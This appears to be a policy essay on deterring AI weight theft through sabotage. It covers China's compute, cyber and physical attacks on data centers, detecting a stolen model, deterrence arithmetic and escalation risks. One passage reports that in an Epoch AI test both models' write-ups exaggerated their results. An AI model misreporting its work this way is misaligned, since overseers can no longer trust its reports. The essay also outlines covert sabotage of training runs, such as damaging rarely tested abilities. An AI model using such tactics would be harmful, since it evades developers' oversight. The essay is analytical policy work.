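*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centers in China, with over 60 operators and a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Horinger's AI chips use about 170 megawatts, or 0.7% of that. China's AI compute is more concentrated than this figure suggests, because the total includes data centers of every kind, many of which would be of little use for training. Everlyn and colleagues also note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, so an attacker may be able to see a large site clearly without knowing its share of the rival's compute.

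China would have more trouble replacing lost chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. At that rate, Huawei would need about half a year to replace a loss equal to one week of Nvidia's production.

An attack that destroys chips could delay a Chinese project for much longer than one that cuts off its power, since power can come back in days and the chips would be hard to replace. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to load weights and data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

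### Covert interference with training

Sabotage is easy to disguise as ordinary hardware failure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers who see that many failures won't suspect sabotage by a foreign government each time.

An attack that looks like ordinary bad luck may do little damage. If extra hardware failures waste 5% of a four-month training run, the developer loses about six days. A bigger effect would be harder to dismiss as chance.

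An attacker could instead try to damage the model itself. In his paper for MIRI, Abecassis doubts that this would achieve much, because developers track a model's performance closely during the main training run and can return to a version saved before the damage. The delay therefore depends mostly on how long the interference goes unnoticed. If the developer discovers it after two weeks, it loses two weeks of training plus the time it spends investigating. If it discovers the interference only at the end of a four-month run, it may have to repeat the whole run.

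The developer may also struggle to tell when the damage began. Abecassis concedes that the developer might not notice it immediately. A careful saboteur would try to damage an ability that the developer rarely tests, so that the usual measurements looked normal. But the saboteur would then find it hard to know whether the attack had worked, and a government can't rely on a delay it can't measure when deciding how urgently to prepare its defenses.

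Covert sabotage is least useful against the stolen model itself, because its developer had already trained it before the theft. A saboteur can only disrupt the thief's further training. If that training fails or produces a disappointing model, the thief can restart from the stolen weights and keep using the stolen model in the meantime. The thief therefore depends less on any single training run than a developer with no other good model would.

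### Overt cyberattacks and the example of Stuxnet

An overt cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply might stop work there at once, but the operators might be able to restart the site within days.

An attack that shut down 60% of a project's compute for one week would delay the project by about four days, so the attacker would need 26 such attacks to cause a 3.6-month delay. The operators would probably fix the flaw that each attack exploited before the next one, so the attacker would have to keep finding new flaws. One attack that permanently damaged the equipment might delay the project longer than many that only switched it off.

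Stuxnet shows that malicious software can physically damage equipment in a heavily guarded program. The effect of a covert attack like this, as with an overt one, depends on how much of the equipment the attacker can reach. Abecassis says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an AI project lost 11% of its capacity for a year, the formula above would give a delay of about 1.3 months.

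People still disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback from the whole cyber campaign at 18 months to two years, while skeptics pointed out that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. The officials' estimate could be right even though most of the centrifuges survived, because engineers who don't know why their machines are breaking may slow down or stop the healthy ones too. An AI developer that no longer trusted its chips might do the same, adding to the delay from the damage itself.

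Abecassis thinks AI hardware would be hard to disable completely. It is spread over many places, often differs in design and may belong to several organizations. An attack that works at one site may therefore fail at the next, and operators who notice it spreading can protect the remaining hardware by turning off the power. He expects an attack to cause a slowdown.

His argument is weaker against a country that standardizes its chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei owns the AI chips at Horinger, which are probably only two closely related types. An attacker could use a flaw in their common software at many Huawei sites. Export controls may unintentionally make this more likely, because they push Chinese developers to depend on a few domestic suppliers. But if the stolen model was good enough at hacking, the thief could use it to look for such flaws first.

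### Physical attacks and the Gulf war

Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI security, warned in 2025 that relatively cheap attacks could disable AI data centers for months. Less than a year later, Iran damaged several data centers during its war with the United States and Israel.

The clearest evidence that data centers can be disrupted comes from the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its account of drone strikes on its own facilities. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported in early March that, according to AWS, drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, also damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places. Kahn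 (2026) reported in *Fortune* that all three facilities went offline and that the outages affected banking and payments.

In April, the failure of another part of AWS's Bahrain operation took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, Amazon expected its UAE region to take several months to recover, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In July, Iranian state media said cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. AWS had moved its operations elsewhere in early April, Morales noted in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026), so even a successful strike would have interrupted little.

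Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that as of September 15 AWS could no longer recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers kept separate from a cloud company's others so that a fire or power failure in one zone doesn't spread. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and was more than this design could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted that AWS had given no date for reopening the damaged sites.

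The Gulf strikes therefore support the claim that a physical attack can disable a data center for a long time. The six months in the example above is, if anything, too short for a badly damaged site, since some of AWS's facilities were out of service for longer. An attacker may not need a direct hit, because a nearby explosion can cut a building's power or cause flooding even if the building survives.

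They also show that destroying computing capacity is different from destroying data. Most AWS customers had already moved by September, using backups where they had them, and only data with no copy elsewhere was permanently lost. A thief with a spare copy of the stolen weights could also move to another site if it had chips there.

The United States would probably find it harder to disable China's AI industry than Iran found it to damage sites across the Gulf. Those sites were within range of Iranian drones. Horinger is deep inside China, and an American attack would have to get past a much stronger military's defenses. Abecassis also doubts that conventional weapons could reach enough of the hardware. China may have dozens of sites that matter to a large AI project, in which case destroying two or three would cause only a modest delay.

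### Dispersal, burial and isolation

The war has led the UAE to revise its plan to put a 5-gigawatt AI project on a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. It will now probably build a network of data centers across the country instead, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. Officials are also considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors, and backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned and the details were under continuous review.

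In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first phase of the campus, with a map purportedly showing its location. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters. If Iran could find a data center under construction in another country, the United States and China can probably find each other's largest ones.

Spreading a project over several sites limits the damage one attack can do. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of disabling its target site. The expected loss is 80% of the project's compute if all of it is at that site, but only 8% if it is split equally among ten sites. The attacker could target all ten, but that would be a much bigger and more conspicuous operation.

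A single training run is harder to spread out because the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights, and long distances slow this down. Developers can make the sites exchange information less often, though this may make training less efficient. If one site fails, the others can continue from a recently saved version, so the attack slows the run instead of stopping it. Dispersal protects a run better against missiles than against hackers, because the sites may all depend on the same control software or the same few network links, and an attack on those could stop the whole run.

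Putting the chips underground protects them from many physical attacks but takes so long that the project may fall behind anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to add several years. If the capacity of the largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years. An underground site designed to match today's largest data center would then open with about 3% of the capacity of the largest one at that time. Builders could plan for a much bigger site from the start, but they would have to predict what kinds of chips and cooling it would need. Hendrycks and colleagues think that expanding an underground site tenfold after construction would be prohibitively difficult, and that a rival could sabotage the project during construction.

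These difficulties mostly concern the largest sites. Reuters reports that Emirati officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains, and that the United States, China and Europe already have data centers in disused mines, bunkers or caves. A state that stole a model could run it for its intelligence agencies at a site like these while leaving its main training sites above ground.

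A government can also air-gap a data center, which means disconnecting it from outside networks. The attacker then needs an insider or a way to get malicious software in through equipment or maintenance. This makes a cyberattack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet reached Iran's enrichment plant even though the plant was not connected to the internet. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks do little damage partly because China has isolated its main site, but isolation would not have protected the site from an attack on the power plant beside it.

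No single arrangement protects a project against every kind of attack. A developer that spreads a training run over ten sites has to connect them, which gives hackers more opportunities, while putting everything in one isolated place creates an easier target for missiles. Air-gapping also prevents a site from serving ordinary customers over the internet, so a company would need other chips for its commercial business. A government could accept these drawbacks for security, but the project would become slower and more expensive before anyone attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja count that as a success for deterrence, but it is a smaller success for a victim of theft, because the thief still has the model.

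### Running a stolen model

Training a model and running it give an attacker different targets. During training, thousands of chips work on the same set of weights for months, and a fault in one part of the system can hold up the rest. After training, each group of chips can load its own copy of the model and answer questions independently. If one group fails, the thief can send that group's questions to another.

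Running a stolen model can take very few chips. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight fits on 16 H100 chips, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. A site with 80,000 H100s could run 5,000 copies at once, and if an attacker destroyed half the site, the rest could still run 2,500. The thief could also rent space from one of the many commercial operators in China, where an agency running the model on a few dozen chips would look like any other customer.

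Losing 60% of its AI compute would still hurt a country that wanted to use the stolen model throughout its economy. But hackers and weapons researchers need so few chips that the government could protect their work by cutting off ordinary users, who would then bear most of the damage.

Theft also lets a state skip training, the stage at which its project would have been most vulnerable. Training an equally good model itself would have required a great many chips for months, and rivals could have tried to stop it at any point. An attack on the state's largest data centers after the theft can delay its next model, but can't prevent it from acquiring the stolen one.

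### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Abecassis reports that players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. As of April 2025, he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any scenario.

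He acknowledges that this is a limited sample. It is also weak evidence about the real world, because the outcome depends partly on what the organizers and players assume about sabotage. If they think data centers are easy to repair, their simulated attacks will cause only short delays. The damage in the Gulf suggests recovery can take a long time. But AWS could move customers to other regions because Iran had damaged only a small part of its worldwide network. A state trying to halt a rival's AI development would have to disable most of the rival's suitable data centers and keep them disabled.

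## Whether the threat would be believed

The ability to sabotage a rival's AI project deters the rival only if it expects an attack. A government thinking of stealing a model would ask exactly what might provoke the victim, whether the victim would discover the theft in time, and whether the victim would then dare to act.

### Where the red line lies

A rule against copying another country's model weights is easy to state, but the victim will probably learn of a theft late, if at all. By then the thief may have used the model for months. The victim could also draw a line at certain uses of the stolen model, such as automating AI research. MAIM's proponents suggest a similar line at an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies do now.

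Evidence from late 2026 shows how hard that distinction is to draw. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

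METR had eleven weeks of access inside Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not rule out either a modest speed-up in AI R&D or a tripling. It reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a foreign government without spies in the company would know much less.

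Even a numerical threshold has proved hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, the company thought it might already have passed that mark, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

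A rival's intelligence service will struggle to judge whether an AI company has crossed a threshold the company wrote itself any better than other informed people, who can disagree about it for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

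A test published in October gave a very different impression. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though progress had been exceptionally fast.

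Both findings can be right, because AI can double a company's rate of progress while people still choose the problems and check the results. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up software improvements by two to three times to double overall progress, which also depends on chips. Those improvements depend on experiments, which also need chips, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a developer could be a long way toward a recursion while its staff still had plenty to do. As the factor rises from ten to twenty or fifty, the staff's work stops mattering at some point, but no obvious change marks when this happens.

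Outsiders may find this harder to judge as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In Epoch AI's test, both models' write-ups exaggerated their results, which the researchers discovered only by checking the underlying work. A spy who stole only the write-ups would have wrongly reported that both models succeeded.

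A state that wants to avoid provoking its rivals can exploit the lack of a clear line by advancing in small steps, which Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* calls "salami-slicing".

### When an unclear line still deters

Delaney also gives the best short reply to this objection. NATO has never said exactly what would make a member shoot down a Russian jet or drone, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly point out that laws restrain people even with words as vague as "reasonable". They accept that a line at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but expect governments to clarify better lines through continuing talks.

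Ambiguity works best when a state loses little by keeping its distance, such as when a Russian pilot stays out of NATO airspace. A developer that stays well clear of automating its research may lose the race, so it has a strong reason to test how far it can go. Theft is more like the airspace case, since a state can stay clear of the line by not stealing. The victim can therefore be precise about the act it forbids and vague about the response. But ambiguity does not make a thief more likely to be caught, so a state may still steal in the hope of escaping detection.

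### What the victim needs to see

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably judge a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, American analysts might conclude that it was surging ahead, and the United States would then sabotage a harmless project. Analysts might also miss a new model architecture, and the United States would do nothing while China moved into an unbeatable lead.

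Arnold expects such mistakes partly because intelligence agencies watch chips and data centers, which are easier to count than better algorithms or more efficient use of data, though these may matter as much. Senior officials from two administrations said they were surprised when DeepSeek released R1, having needed much less infrastructure than American developers. A breakthrough might also be over before analysts understood it. The work is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites, and a government that feared sabotage might release false information to appear further behind than it was.

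A state that attacked whenever evidence raised the alarm might often attack by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to a recursion, and that the evidence would raise the alarm in 80% of such cases and 20% of harmless ones. In 100 cases, there would be 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only about 31% of alarms would be correct. A frightened government might attack anyway, because it would consider a missed breakthrough much worse than a needless attack. Arnold fears that each side would see the other reasoning this way and try to attack first.

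The victim of a theft doesn't need to guess what the copy can do, because it has the original model. But it does need to discover the theft, identify the thief and learn what the thief is doing with the model. An American victim would be poorly placed to do the last of these if the thief were Chinese. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, since they have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions, although many Chinese companies publish their models. He also points out that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal from it. If the victim breaks into the thief's laboratories to look for its own weights, the thief may think it is also there to steal.

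### What outsiders can learn about a stolen model in use

Most research on monitoring AI from outside concerns compliance with possible treaties, but a victim could use the same methods to look for a stolen copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could run about 600 copies of a trillion-weight model, at 16 chips each. The victim would find many larger data centers but could not tell from a satellite photograph which models they were running.

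Business records help to some extent. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest belong to unidentified owners in China. Epoch AI has located only 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

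A state can also hide a large site if it plans ahead. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea. This would be so expensive and so hard to maintain that only a state determined to hide the project would try. A disused mine with its own power supply would be more practical. Satellites are most likely to detect either site during construction, so a victim that starts looking only after a theft may be too late.

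Power use is a similarly limited way to detect AI computing. One hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and analysts who study a power grid could notice that load. A determined state might generate the power off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. At the same rate, 16 chips draw about 21 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building's power use.

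Measurements taken closer to the chips reveal more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip, five seconds at a time, while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from running a model and from other work with 97% accuracy. When they tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, an improved detector still caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm that training gives to an entire data center's power use, but it relies on simulated data.

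Someone, probably an inspector or an agent, would have to install these meters at the thief's site. The victim could then detect that the thief was training a model, perhaps an improved version of the stolen one, but could not tell whose model the chips were running, because a stolen model answering questions draws power much as a homegrown one does.

Satellites can't show this, so the victim would need a person on the inside or access to the thief's computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, leaks, whistleblowers and intercepted communications among the available sources. One well-placed engineer could settle the question, but the victim could hardly publish such a source's evidence to justify an attack, and a small intelligence unit with a stolen model would have few people to recruit.

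Inspections might provide the missing evidence if the thief allowed them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares monitoring AI with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests. Each inspection would have reassured the inspecting country but exposed the other to espionage. Daley expects the same problem with AI, since inspections that prove more also reveal more. A country whose weights have just been stolen would be especially reluctant to open its own data centers in return.

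### Two conditions for a believable threat

Suppose the victim has seen enough to act. It will attack only if

p × V > r × C,

where p is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, V is the value to the victim of delaying the thief, r is the chance that the thief retaliates and C is what the retaliation would cost. Before the theft, meanwhile, the thief will hold back only if

q × H > G,

where q is the chance that it will suffer for the theft, H is the harm it would suffer and G is what it gains from the weights. The conditions are linked. If the thief can see that the victim would lose by attacking, it will put q at zero, however terrible the threatened harm.

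The numbers in this example are illustrative. The thief gains 10 points from the weights. The victim has a 50% chance of discovering the theft and identifying the thief in time, and any attack has a 60% chance of success.

A quiet cyberattack has a 60% chance of giving the victim a delay worth 20 points, an expected gain of 12. It also carries a 20% chance of retaliation, in which the victim would lose 50 points, an expected loss of 10. The victim would therefore attack. But the thief would lose only 20 points if the attack succeeded, and the chance that the victim both catches the thief and succeeds is 30%. The thief expects to lose 6 points to sabotage and gain 10 from the theft, so it steals the weights.

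The victim could threaten a missile strike instead. The delay would be worth 30 points to the victim, and the thief would lose 50 points from the damage. If the thief believed the threat, it would expect to lose 15 points by stealing the weights, so it would leave them alone. However, a strike would carry a 50% chance of retaliation, in which the victim would lose 100 points. The victim would therefore expect to lose 50 points to gain 18, and the thief can work this out too.

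| Threat | Victim's expected gain | Victim's expected loss | Would the victim attack? | Thief's expected harm | Would the thief steal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet cyberattack, 50% chance of catching the thief | 12 | 10 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| Missile strike, 50% chance of catching the thief | 18 | 50 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Quiet cyberattack, 90% chance of catching the thief | 12 | 10 | Yes | 10.8 | No |

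In this example, the thief believes the mild threat but would steal anyway, and doesn't believe the severe threat, which would otherwise be frightening enough to prevent the theft. The last row shows that the mild threat is enough if the victim becomes good enough at catching thieves. Better detection doesn't raise the risk of war the way a heavier attack does, and it would be useful even to a government with no intention of sabotaging anyone.

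In the example, the victim expects to gain only slightly more than it loses by attacking. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 45%, its expected gain drops to 9 points, less than the 10 it expects to lose, and it no longer attacks. It also doesn't attack if it discovers the theft so late that delaying the thief is worth 10 points rather than 20, because its expected gain is then only 6 points. A thief confident of staying hidden for a few months could therefore discount the threat even if it expected the victim to find out eventually.

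A victim might also attack at a loss to make its next threat more convincing, which the condition leaves out. If a reputation for keeping its word were worth 5 points, the victim that discovered the theft late would expect a total gain of 11 and would attack after all. This reasoning makes most sense for a government that expects many more theft attempts, and less if the thief already has the model it wanted or if an intelligence recursion is so close that there may be no next time.

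### Showing that the threat is real

Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge. This is difficult with cyberattacks, because if a government reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, the other side will repair it. A potential thief must therefore take the threat of a cyberattack largely on trust, although known operations such as Stuxnet provide some evidence of what a state was once able and willing to do. A government can display its missiles without making them less useful, but the thief has most reason to doubt that they would be used. If only missile threats were left, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, the victim in the example above would have no believable threat.

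Political leaders may hesitate even when the calculation favors an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks whether they would order aggressive sabotage and whether slow-moving governments would have the means ready in time. In two historical cases, fear of a rising rival led people to consider extreme measures that governments never took, which is not encouraging for MAIM. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program but never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which never took place.

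Delaney notes that cyberattacks between states are already normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. This could change quickly. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on a data center would seem much less outlandish, and a threat dismissed in peacetime might be believed.

### The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review

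A state considering sabotage must also weigh the threats its target has made. Wildeford and Delaney cite as one example the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China hacked an American AI project, it could risk nuclear war, and its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

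A tiny chance of nuclear war can outweigh everything else in the victim's condition. If a would-be saboteur counted such a war as a loss of 1,000 points on the scale used above, a 1% chance of it would add 10 points to the expected loss. The quiet cyberattack, which had been favored by 12 points to 10, would then be a bad idea.

Probably no one would see even a 1% chance of a nuclear strike over a spoiled training run. Nobody dies when a model turns out worse than expected, and the developer may not know that it was attacked. The American threat is more plausible against a cyberattack that blacks out a region to stop one data center. The threat therefore most discourages the more destructive forms of sabotage, which are also the most likely to cause a long delay.

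The review matters more for retaliation after a theft than for deterring the theft, since copying a file damages nothing. If China stole an American model and the United States sabotaged a Chinese project in response, the review would help deter China from retaliating with a devastating cyberattack. That lowers r for the United States and makes its threat of sabotage more believable. If the United States were the thief, the same policy would discourage China from punishing it. China could adopt a similar policy, which would make both countries' threats of sabotage less believable.

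### Delaney's estimates

Delaney divides MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. The first step is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 70%. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance, roughly, that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay development by at least six months. If it does, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The probability that all three steps happen is therefore about 25%.

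Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM's dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But by Delaney's own definitions, the first two steps already include a six-month delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China causes such a delay and the United States then gives way. It is not the chance that a threat of sabotage would be believed, or that deterrence would work without an attack. The steps also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

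The estimates are judgment calls, and the reasons behind them are more informative than the numbers. Influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might not anticipate the danger. China has also issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so Americans might mistake a real one for a bluff. Delaney thinks escalating gradually could correct that impression.

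All three steps change when the saboteur is the victim of a theft. Suppose China has stolen an American model. The first step is then that the United States expects to lose nearly all its power as a result. This is much less likely, because theft usually lets the thief catch up rather than pull far ahead. If the probability of this step were 30% instead of 70% and the other two stayed the same, the product of the three would fall from 25% to about 11%. A theft just before a recursion would be more alarming, especially if the thief had enough chips to start its own. The United States might also attack for lesser reasons, such as recovering its lead, but it would presumably accept less risk for them.

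The second step, in which the victim attacks and causes a six-month delay, is uncertain. The theft would make an attack easier to justify at home, and an American government would have better AI and more chips than most saboteurs. But it would have to discover the theft and be sure who did it, whereas a state sabotaging the leader under MAIM already knows whose project it fears. Delaney also mentions theft as a reason not to sabotage. If China can keep stealing American weights deep into a recursion, the United States may never gain a large lead, and China would have little need to attack. An American threat that stopped such thefts could therefore make Chinese sabotage more likely.

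The last step, backing down, changes most in the case of theft. In Delaney's version, the United States backs down by slowing its AI development, which China could at least partly observe, and China might agree to slow its own in exchange. A thief cannot back down as clearly, because nobody could verify that it had deleted the weights. It could more convincingly stop a large training run based on the stolen model, since satellites and meters have some chance of detecting one. A victim that wants its threat to influence the thief after the theft would do better to demand a halt to such training than to demand its model back.

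## How sabotage could escalate

A victim that sabotages the thief's AI project controls only the first attack. What happens next depends on how the thief interprets the attack, who else it harms and what other quarrels the two countries have at the time. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on AGI, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they were studying leaders who choose war to protect their position, and a war could also start with a much smaller action that goes wrong.

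### Sabotage answered in kind

Suppose the United States responds to a theft by disabling a Chinese training site for ten days. If China regards the theft as ordinary espionage, it will think the United States attacked first, and it may disable an American site in return. Each government also feels its own losses more keenly than the attacker expects. If each counts its loss as 25% greater than the attacker intended and retaliates to match, the second attack causes an outage of 12.5 days, the third about 16 and the tenth about 75, even though neither government is trying to escalate.

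Either side could stop the escalation by letting an attack go unanswered, which is easier if the public never hears of it. In Root's models of the race to AGI, repeated rounds made the rivalry less stable, although in game theory players who expect to face each other again often learn restraint. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes and of "wonder weapons" that follow an AGI breakthrough also made the rivalry less stable.

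The thief may also retaliate against a different kind of target if it cannot reach a comparable one. *Red Kraken*, an account of a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has had access to American communications, energy, transportation and water systems. American officials regard this as preparation for disruption in a crisis. If Beijing used that access to retaliate for an attack on a Chinese AI laboratory, it would hit American towns, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept this as a response in kind.

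### An attack mistaken for the start of a war

Hackers who want to shut down a data center may first have to enter the power or telecommunications network that serves it, perhaps months ahead. The same access could let them black out a region on the first day of a war, and defenders who find them in the network cannot tell which they intend.

Suppose Chinese engineers discover such an intrusion during a tense month. Beijing puts some of its forces on alert and moves missile launchers out of their bases. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington raises its own alert. To Chinese officers, the American alert looks like confirmation that the intrusion was preparation for war. If the saboteurs then cut the power as planned, they may also cut the communications those officers need to find out what is happening.

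Even deliberate restraint can look threatening. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organize for American and Chinese participants. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight.

An incident in spring 2026 shows how quickly military forces can act on a mistake. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an analyst had misidentified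 the cargo. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had used a language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

Biddle's title claims more than the evidence supports. The story relies on four anonymous sources, the Americans never boarded the ship, and nobody knows how China would have reacted if they had. No AI system acted on its own, either. But the incident is relevant to weight theft. After a theft, the victim's analysts would be under pressure to name a culprit within days, they would probably use AI to sift the evidence, and a confidently worded report could reach military commanders before anyone had checked it.

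### Data centers with more than one user

An attacker trying to stop a training run may hit something else, because the same building, power line or network often serves many customers. For example, banks had outages after Iran's strikes in the Gulf. People could die if a hospital lost its records or a city lost its water pumps, and a government that might have ignored a spoiled training run would then be under pressure to respond.

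Sabotage could also escalate if the target serves military users. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a joint contract, so an attack on a commercial data center in the United States could interrupt military work. China also encourages its civilian technology companies to serve its armed forces. If a Chinese site processed warning data or carried orders to missile units, an attack on it could look like an attempt to disable those systems before a larger strike. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on command and warning systems among those that might lead to a nuclear response.

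The attacker's intentions count for little here, because the target has to decide how to respond based on the effects. An attacker can reduce the risk of escalation by learning who uses a site, but this is hard when the users are secret, as military users are most likely to be. Building data centers in remote places protects civilians, but it doesn't separate the customers who share the chips.

### Attacking before the chance is gone

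According to a RAND passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and thinks using force to prevent this is worthwhile. The victim of a theft has a second reason to hurry if the thief is moving its chips underground or copying the weights to new sites, because an attack that would work today may fail next month.

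A victim that acts in haste is more likely to attack the wrong country. Suppose the victim is 80% sure who stole the weights, and an attack on the real thief today would have a 70% chance of causing a delay worth 20 points. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.7 × 20, or 11.2 points, which exceeds the expected loss of 10 points from retaliation. Another month of investigation would make the victim certain, but the chance of success would fall to 45% and the expected gain to 9 points, which is less than the expected loss. The victim therefore attacks now, despite a 20% chance of hitting an innocent country.

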